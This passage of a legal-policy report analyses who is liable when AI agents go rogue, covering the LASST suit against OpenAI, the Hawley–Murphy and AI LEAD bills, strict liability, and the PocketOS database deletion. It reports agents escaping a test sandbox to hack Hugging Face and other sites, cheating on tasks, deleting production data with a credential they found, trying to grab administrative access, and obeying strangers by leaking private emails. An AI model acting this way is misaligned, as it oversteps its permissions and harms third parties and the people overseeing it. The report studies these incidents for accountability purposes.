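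LASST cites California's AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents. But OpenAI can still argue that LASST has failed to prove that anybody at the company acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. LASST's best evidence is the June and July alerts, but they showed agents abusing OpenAI's own server. A judge would have to decide whether knowing about that is close enough to knowing about an intrusion into somebody else's server.

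LASST's other difficulty is that the agents did not break into its own systems. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023. AB 316 refers to AI that "caused a harm to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may dispute whether the statute covers harm that fell mainly on Hugging Face.

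OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case is at an early stage, and no ruling on these points has been reported. CNBC described the lawsuit as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its own rogue systems. California's attorney general has since brought the state's own case, which does not depend on whether LASST was harmed.

### Expecting a harm without being able to predict it

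A negligence claim would depend on whether a reasonable person in OpenAI's position would have expected harm of that kind, not on whether OpenAI intended it. AI agents complicate this because their failures can be very predictable across many uses even when no individual failure is.

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan released results from 25 scenarios that measure how often agents cheat on their tasks. If a model cheats in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below gives the number of runs at which that chance first exceeds one half.

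| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in 1,000 runs | Runs until a cheat is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 1 |

At a cheating rate of 4.1%, the next run probably won't involve cheating, but 1,000 comparable runs should produce about 41 cases, and a total below 25 or above 60 would be surprising. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which ones.

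What a defendant should have expected therefore depends on how many runs they can see. If the agent in version C of the coffee-grinder case ignores an express ban on fake reviews in 4.1% of tasks, a provider whose customers set 10,000 such tasks a month should expect about 410 violations. The shop's owner, who sets the task once and has never seen the figure, has good reason to expect none. This difference in foreseeability is a strong reason to consider the provider's responsibility first.

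The formula probably understates the danger for agents that can influence one another, because their runs are not independent. A tendency that appears in one run in 1,000 should appear about ten times among 10,000 agents. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery could then spread to all the others that read the message board.

Test rates like Gray Swan's are weaker evidence about real use. Testers choose scenarios that are likely to reveal cheating, and most everyday tasks are less likely to prompt it. An average can also hide differences that matter to a deployer. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all 25. Most cheating also harms nobody outside the task, so the cheating rate doesn't measure how often agents injure third parties.

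After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that its customers use. This is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but it could weaken its legal defense because it suggests that easy precautions were available. OpenAI could reply that a test of what a model can do has to leave out whatever restrains it. That is a fair point about filters that block the model's actions, but a monitor that only alerts a human would not have affected the results.

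Foreseeability also isn't enough to establish negligence. Every car manufacturer can expect fatal accidents, but that doesn't make it negligent. Under Learned Hand's formula, a court would still have to weigh the burden of the precautions OpenAI left out against the likelihood and severity of the harm. For example, OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off in July until someone had worked out how the agents had been communicating. That would have delayed some research, while the actual loss included weeks of investigation at several companies.

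A defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not how it happens. This weakens OpenAI's best defense, which is that it fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents got out in July through flaws nobody had discovered. Tucker reports that Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. OpenAI did have a lock, so a closer comparison is an owner whose tiger has already got out into the yard, and who repairs that part of the fence and opens the cage again two days later.

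### Each incident makes the next one less surprising

A company that has the same accident in 2027 will be in a weaker position than OpenAI was in July, because each incident that becomes public makes it harder for the next defendant to claim surprise. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned publicly that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) covers the debate over how to make AI companies face consequences for their agents' hacks when existing law may have no clear-cut answer, but an argument from past incidents needs no new law.

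A developer could not easily avoid responsibility by pointing out that its competitors' tests leaked too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed warnings of a storm and lost their barges in it. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The argument is weaker against people further from the laboratories. A shopkeeper who heard that a developer had switched off a model's safeguards and told it to hack would not learn from this that a marketing agent might libel a competitor. To foresee that, the shopkeeper would need to have heard about a more similar incident, such as the attack on Shambaugh.

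Using past incidents to judge whether a harm was foreseeable gives companies a reason to keep quiet, since an incident nobody hears about cannot show that others should have expected the next one. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and that OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers had found them. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. However, a company's internal records can still be used against it, and OpenAI's alerts would be evidence against OpenAI whether or not it had published them.

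### When somebody else's act breaks the chain

A careless defendant can escape liability if a superseding cause came between the carelessness and the harm. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a street excavation, badly injuring a worker. The contractor had not put up a proper barrier, but argued that the driver was to blame. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the contractor because a car entering the site was the danger that made it careless to leave out the barrier, even though nobody could have predicted that particular driver or seizure.

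By that reasoning, an agent's own choice will rarely count as a superseding cause when the company was supposed to contain the agent. A developer builds a sandbox because agents may try to leave, so an agent that leaves has not introduced a new and independent risk. The "GO" message does not help OpenAI either, because another of its agents sent it. In California, AB 316 would bar a defendant from using the agent's autonomy as a defense anyway.

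An agent's choice can matter more to a user's or deployer's responsibility when it causes a harm quite unlike anything that person risked. Suppose the coffee shop's agent, asked to raise the shop's rating, broke into the review site and copied its customers' passwords. Someone using a marketing agent might fear that it would post fake reviews, but not that it would steal passwords. The owner could argue, even in California, that nobody in that position would have expected the theft. That argument relies on foreseeability, so the owner would not need to claim that the agent was an independent actor.

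A malicious prompt is more likely to count as a superseding cause because the user deliberately chose the harm. Someone who sells a kitchen knife to an apparently ordinary customer is not responsible if that customer stabs someone. How far this protects a developer depends on how difficult the misuse was. If a user spent days getting around safeguards that stop nearly everybody else, the user's act looks independent. If the agent attacks a company's servers as soon as a user asks, the safeguards should have prevented that misuse, and a court could hold both the user and the developer liable.

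The same test counts against the provider in version D if it sold the agent with no real defence against prompt injection. The stranger who hid the instruction in a web page acted deliberately, but this kind of attack is well known, so the provider could not call it unforeseeable.

OpenAI is making a related argument about a human criminal. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company with so many users can expect a few of them to be planning violence, but it cannot know from this which ones. Anything in the gunman's own conversations that pointed to an attack would be stronger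 evidence for the plaintiff. New York's highest court set a high bar for foreseeability in the Buffalo case.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, have proposed to deal with the intent problem by amending the CFAA. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes what it would require of each:

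- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. Murphy wants executives to face the possibility of prison.

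The rule for developers would change the law most, because it would require a failure to take care instead of an intention to break in. Nearly every leading developer would meet its knowledge condition, since they all test their models' hacking abilities, as OpenAI was doing when its agents got out. A case against a developer would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the alerts in May, June and July would be directly relevant.

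The rule for operators is narrower. A business that runs an agent without suspecting it might hack anyone would not be liable, which seems right for the shopkeeper. But the bill could encourage operators to learn as little as possible about their agents, unless courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge here too.

Sending people to prison for something they merely "should have known" would be unusual, because criminal law normally requires more than ordinary carelessness. This objection is weaker against the civil half of the bill, which would give victims like Hugging Face a claim they now lack under the CFAA. Developers of open-weight models would have a separate worry, because a court would have to decide what precautions are reasonable for a model they no longer control. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the coffee-grinder rival, and probably would not help a company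 like PocketOS, whose agent already had permission to use its systems.

The bill has not become law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

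At the hearing, Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it." His bill is more lenient, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not have to pay even if its agent caused harm. Ohm urged the senators to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

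## Liability without proof of intent or carelessness

In its broadest form, strict liability for AI would make whoever introduces a risky product or activity pay for the harm it causes, whether they supplied a neutral tool or helped to make the result unlawful. A victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have a much simpler case, because they would not have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew in June. Supporters argue that the company chose to take the risk, earns money from it, and can usually do more to reduce it than a stranger can. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that people who don't bear the costs of the risks they create feel freer to take them.

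The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for American states. Its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives another reason, arguing that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few companies have the evidence about design, training and safety.

### What the victim must prove

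Three bodies of law already make people pay without proof that they were careless, but each requires proof of something else.

| Basis of liability | What the victim must prove, besides the harm |
|---|---|
| Defective product | The product had a defect in its design or warnings, and the defect caused the harm |
| Employer-style liability | Someone working for the defendant committed a wrong within the scope of the work |
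| Dangerous activity | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm |

A design defect makes every copy of a product unsafe. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is close to asking whether the maker was careless, so "strict" product liability is often less strict than it sounds. A product has a warning defect if the seller failed to tell users about a risk it should have foreseen. A warning to the coffee shop's owner would have protected the rival only if the owner had acted on it.

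Product liability law is also hard to apply to agents for two other reasons. American courts have typically classified software as a service, not a product, as Haykel notes, although this may be changing. The courts also rarely allow product claims for purely financial losses, such as the rival's lost customers. Claims for physical injury fit product law much better. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication, which led to her death.

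Employer-style liability has no such limit on the kind of harm, and it applies however careful the employer was. But the victim still has to prove that the employee did something wrong. If a bus driver hits a cyclist whom no driver could have avoided, the bus company pays nothing. Since the law doesn't treat software as capable of committing a wrong, a court would have to ask whether the agent's actions would have been wrongful if a person had taken them. A human copywriter who invented the claim about repacked grinders could be liable for it, so whoever stood in the employer's position would pay. The court would still have to decide whether that was the shop or the provider.

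The rule on dangerous activities comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. Someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage its escape causes, however carefully they kept it. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI programs probably qualify, and that a lawyer could use the rule against a company that loses control of an AI system meant to stay in a sandbox. He thinks AI companies strengthen such a case with their own warnings, including the many pages on extraordinary risks in Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public.

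Desai concedes that the rule does not cover activities in common use. That probably excludes marketing agents, but perhaps not a test of an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A bigger obstacle for Hugging Face is that modern American statements of the rule concern physical harm, and the intruders took passwords and code. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He is probably right about most agents.

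### Who pays for the remaining risk

Suppose a provider's agent has an 8% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss to an outsider, and a $50,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $80,000 in losses a year (4% of $2 million). That is more than the safeguard costs, so omitting it is careless under Learned Hand's formula.

If the provider buys the safeguard, a 4% chance of the loss remains. Suppose no other available precaution is worth its price. The table shows the average yearly cost to each side, assuming a careless provider must pay for the whole loss.

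| Rule | Safeguard | Provider pays for the safeguard | Provider pays in compensation | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Omitted | $0 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Carelessness | Bought | $50,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Strict liability | Omitted | $0 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | Bought | $50,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

The provider saves money by buying the safeguard under either rule, but the rules differ on who pays for the accidents that still happen. Under a carelessness rule, the victim bears the whole $2 million because the provider has done everything the law expects, whereas under strict liability the provider pays it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties.

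The rules also affect whether the provider runs the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns $100,000 a year before any of these costs. Under a carelessness rule, the provider buys the safeguard and keeps $50,000, even though the safeguard and the remaining accidents together cost $130,000. Under strict liability, the provider would lose $30,000 and would withdraw the agent unless customers were willing to pay more.

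Strict liability also rewards safeguards that no court would yet expect. An invention that cut the remaining risk from 4% to 1% would save a strictly liable provider $60,000 a year, but it would save nothing for a provider that is liable only for carelessness and already counts as careful.

A carelessness rule may even fail against a provider that skips the $50,000 safeguard. The victim must show a more than 50% chance that the safeguard would have prevented this particular loss. Because the safeguard stops only half of such losses, the chance is exactly 50% without further evidence, so the provider could be plainly careless and pay nothing. Sometimes the details of the case will provide that evidence, for example if the safeguard was a filter that blocks exactly what the agent did. Noema argues more generally that developers are liable only for omitting well-established precautions that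 a plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union is about to extend strict product liability to software. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly classifies software and AI as products, and that member states have until December 9, 2026, to implement it. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

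A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that the defect or link is likely and technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for software it still controls, including updates.

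This is a large improvement for a person injured by a commercial agent, but the directive would not help most of the victims discussed so far. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover the customers lost by the coffee-grinder rival or the business data lost by PocketOS, so both victims would have to rely on other national laws.

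### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a federal product liability bill that has not become law. It would let a victim sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it "exercised all possible care".

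The bill would usually give victims less than that phrase suggests. To prove that a design is defective, a victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. If the provider in the worked example had bought the $50,000 safeguard, no such alternative would be left, so the victims would usually bear the remaining 4% risk.

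The bill makes two exceptions. A victim doesn't need to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and this one was not caused solely by something else. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without looking inside the software. The same reasoning might reasonably apply to an agent that posts fake reviews after its owner forbade them.

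Deployers face narrower liability than developers under the bill. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally using the system contrary to its intended use. Otherwise, a court must release the deployer from the case, provided the developer is before the court and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place.

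The bill uses "developer" more broadly than the rest of this report does, to include anyone who designs, codes or owns the system. The coffee shop's provider would therefore count as a developer, along with the company that trained the model. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, which the EU directive does not. But it lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as parties who may sue. If the rival is a company, it might have to persuade an attorney general to bring the case.

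Durbin and Hawley's summary of their bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says it would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. This provision is unusual, and companies would have good reason to object to it, since they can't redesign a product they have already sold.

### The CLAIM Act and narrower proposals

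Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. On October 7, 2026, she released a discussion draft (a text that legislators circulate before formally introducing a bill) of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, Targeted News Service reported. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In the worked example, unlike the Hawley–Murphy hacking bill, this would move the remaining 4% risk from the victim to the developer.

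The Future of Life Institute's bill would also remove the need to prove a defect, but only for catastrophes. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. None of the incidents described so far comes close to the thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage, so the bill would do little about everyday harm from agents.

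Some new proposals keep the carelessness standard. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that current liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate."

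The argument has merit because courts can apply general principles to a new kind of agent without waiting for legislators to predict what it will do, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Calo thinks negligence law can lead AI companies to improve their testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But Bessent's sentence, read literally, describes strict liability, and existing law makes creators liable for only some of what they build.

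Stanciuc also reports a reply from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under existing law. Axios describes a small Australian incident that shows how this could happen. A user asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class, though the user hadn't asked for a hack. If the developer and the provider had also taken reasonable care, the person who lost the place would have nobody to sue for negligence, and nobody would have had the intent that hacking law requires.

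In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) supports using liability to control AI agents but wants to change the law first. Weil's reply does not apply to every agent that breaks the rules. At OpenAI, earlier alerts and repeated escapes give a plaintiff plenty of evidence of carelessness. The gap in the law is harm that occurs despite reasonable care. Employer-style liability would fill that gap most directly, because it depends on whether the conduct would have been wrongful for a person.

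The case for existing law is also weaker because it is unclear how that law applies to AI agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who must pay for a rogue agent's damage or how careful companies have to be. Companies can't respond sensibly to a penalty without knowing when it applies.

Others object to presenting liability as an alternative to regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but rightly sees no reason why this makes regulation unnecessary. Cars are subject to both product liability and safety standards, and compensation is a poor substitute for prevention when the company that caused a loss can't afford to cover it. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI similarly concludes that existing tort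 law does not adequately deter very large harms, but that AI harms will probably be traceable enough for liability to be useful.

### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability is hardest on small companies. If accidents are independent, a provider running 1,000 agents like the one in the worked example should expect about 40 losses a year and can build the $80 million cost into its prices. A startup with one such agent will probably pay nothing in a given year, but it has a 4% chance of a $2 million bill that might bankrupt it.

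The startup could buy insurance for somewhat more than $80,000 a year. If it doesn't, strict liability may not make it careful. Suppose it has only $500,000. It can't lose more than that, so halving an 8% risk is worth just $20,000 to it, less than the $50,000 safeguard costs. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem if insurers charged less for safer agents. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn against relying on insurance without liability, because a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little to insure.

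Exempting small developers from this liability would protect them but leave their victims uncompensated. This tradeoff is explicit in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, which covers only the largest models. That limit is defensible if only those models can cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't suit lesser harms such as fake reviews, which a model of any size can write.

Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint, which is that they would have to pay for harm from uses they can neither see nor stop. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The catastrophe bill would hold a developer responsible for five years after it releases a model's weights, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes. Courts would then have to decide what was foreseeable, which is part of the inquiry that strict liability was supposed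 to avoid.

Users might also take less care if someone else always paid for the damage. An employee at PocketOS left a powerful access token where a coding agent could find it. A company that expected full compensation for a deleted database would have less reason to lock such tokens away or keep separate backups. Courts can deal with this by reducing a careless victim's compensation or, when the victim is an outsider, by making the careless user pay part of it.

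This objection is persuasive against making developers pay for everything, but it doesn't justify leaving all the risk with users. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* concedes that advocates of liability have a point, and questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear it all.

### Misuse, modification and the bill

To decide whether a user misused an agent, a court again has to determine who chose what. Under the AI LEAD Act, the coffee shop's owner probably misused the agent in version A by ordering fake reviews, unless the provider had sold it for that purpose. If the provider never specified an intended use, the court would infer one from the provider's target market and how the provider distributed the product. In versions B and C, the owner asked for lawful marketing and would normally drop out of the case, while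 the provider would remain in it.

Users constantly customise agents, which raises a similar problem. Under the AI LEAD Act, a change is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it altered the product's purpose, function, design or use. The combative personality file in the Shambaugh case would probably not count as substantial, since OpenClaw is built to let its operators write such files. A second model bill, which Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarises, likewise treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably".

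The user's choices also matter when several defendants are liable for the same loss. Suppose a court finds a provider 70% responsible for a $2 million loss and a bankrupt deployer 30% responsible. If each owes only its own share, the victim collects $1.4 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $2 million from the provider, which must then try to recover $600,000 from the deployer. This rule protects victims when a defendant is bankrupt, but it can make a company pay for somebody else's choices.

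The AI LEAD Act oddly provides that each party may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", even though joint and several liability is meant to let a victim collect more than a party's own portion from that party. A court would have to decide which half of the provision to follow. Either way, someone has to calculate the portions. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would base them on each party's "actual contribution to the harm", which is very close to the question strict liability was supposed to set aside.

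Finally, the provider can pass the cost to its customer by contract. Technology agreements typically put the risk on customers, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. The coffee shop's contract doesn't bind the rival, but an indemnity clause could require the shop to reimburse whatever the provider pays. In the worked example, a customer who can't improve the agent would then pay the $80,000 a year, and the provider would lose much of its reason to improve it.

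Both Future of Life Institute bills would void clauses that shift a large developer's liability onto others. The AI LEAD Act would prohibit contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. A provider could argue that an indemnity does neither, since the victim still receives full payment and only the source of the money changes.

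## Agent design and human approval

A company that may have to pay for harm its agent causes needs to know which precautions would prevent it. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is a useful case because four parties could each have prevented it, and two of them have published accounts of it.

### Four chances to save a database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the access token that the agent found. As Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he needed it only to manage web domains, and nothing warned him that it could also be used to delete stored data. The agent used it to delete PocketOS's production data with a single command to the cloud provider, Railway. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings.

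Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups that Sunday, two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive blamed both a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed any action and an old part of Railway's system that deleted data immediately.

| Party | What it controlled | One change that would have prevented the loss |
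|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user and deployer) | Which credentials the agent could find | Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it |
| Cursor (maker of the coding tool) | Which commands ran without a person's approval | Stopping before any command that deletes data |
| Anthropic (developer) | How the model behaves when it lacks a credential | Training it to ask instead of using one it happens to find |
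| Railway (cloud provider) | What a token allowed and how fast a deletion took effect | Delaying deletions so that customers could undo them |

Railway's change was probably the easiest. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the delay did not apply when a program sent the same command. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company extended the delay to programs within days.

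Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says they can't, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach, but Abdelwahab does not describe one limited to changing web domains.

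Anthropic had reason to expect this behaviour. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, much as PocketOS's agent did. The company calls such behaviour "overeager" and had documented it in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

Cursor's part is the least clear. The company advertised guardrails in its documentation that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had set the tool to run commands without asking. If it had, PocketOS gave up a safeguard Cursor offered; otherwise, the safeguard failed. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either.

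Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to live code. By Crane's account, nobody knowingly made that decision. Leaving a key where the agent could find it may still be careless, but it is a different mistake from deliberately giving the agent access.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. The confession is a plausible explanation written after the event, and is weak evidence of why the agent deleted anything.

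None of the four parties chose the deletion, but some of the precautions they could have taken were more dependable than others. Better training makes an agent less likely to use a stray token, while moving the token or delaying the deletion works even when the training fails.

### Duties that follow from the five choices

A careful designer can decide, for each of the five choices (goal, method, content, target and go-ahead), whether the agent may make it alone. No general statute requires designers to do this for every agent, but a court could treat skipping an easy precaution as evidence of carelessness.

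Narrow permissions limit what an agent can damage. An agent that can't reach live data can't delete it, even if it misreads the task. Crane had written safety rules for the project and Cursor had its own, but he concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing." Designers also have to watch for agents that widen permissions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automated check blocked it.

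If an agent has to pause before irreversible actions, a person can decide whether it goes ahead. These pauses need not be frequent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, or about one in 125. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the name of the volume or approving by text message. The text message is the better idea, because an agent can type a name as easily as a person can.

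When pausing for approval is impractical, a way to undo the agent's actions can serve the same purpose if the agent can't reach it. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, during a task that involved renumbering pages. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept older versions that Claude couldn't reach.

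When the user hasn't specified a method, the agent can ask. Claude Code's automated check treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a program doesn't authorise deleting the copies that colleagues share. This rule resembles the test of who specified a choice, but it is difficult to automate. Anthropic tried the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent.

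In version B of the coffee-grinder case, if the agent had asked whether to invite real customers to leave reviews or to write some itself, the owner would have had to choose the method.

An agent should refuse to use a plainly unlawful method, even if the user requests it. The agent in version A, for example, should not write the fake reviews. Claude Code's automated check should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally, which leaves little doubt about who chose it. Agents should refuse only plainly unlawful methods, because an agent that refused everything a lawyer might question would be useless for advertising.

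These duties are least effective at preventing false content. Permissions don't stop an agent from making up a claim about a rival, so whether the false sentence about repacked grinders gets published depends on how the developer trained the model and whether anyone reads the review before it goes out.

### Whose instructions count

A user's right to set an agent's goal means little if strangers can set it too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this risk by giving agents their own email accounts, chat access, storage and control of a virtual computer. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, but most of the researchers did not own the agent they were dealing with.

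The agents did most of what non-owners asked, provided it didn't look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another test, the same agent agreed to keep a non-owner's secret and then, with that person's approval, wiped its own email setup to protect the secret. The owner had to reinstall the setup, but the secret was still in the mailbox. A second agent refused a direct request for a social security number but forwarded the whole email containing it, along with bank and medical details.

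The agents did refuse some requests, including one to help forge emails. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are, and they used early software with few restrictions. The failures are still informative because the agents judged a request mainly by how harmful it looked, when they should also have checked who was making it.

The paper leaves open whether the person who requested the private emails or the person who built the agent without adequate safeguards is responsible for the disclosure, but both can be. The person who requested the emails was a stranger who chose to have them disclosed, and whoever let strangers write to an agent with access to a private mailbox should have expected someone to ask for its contents.

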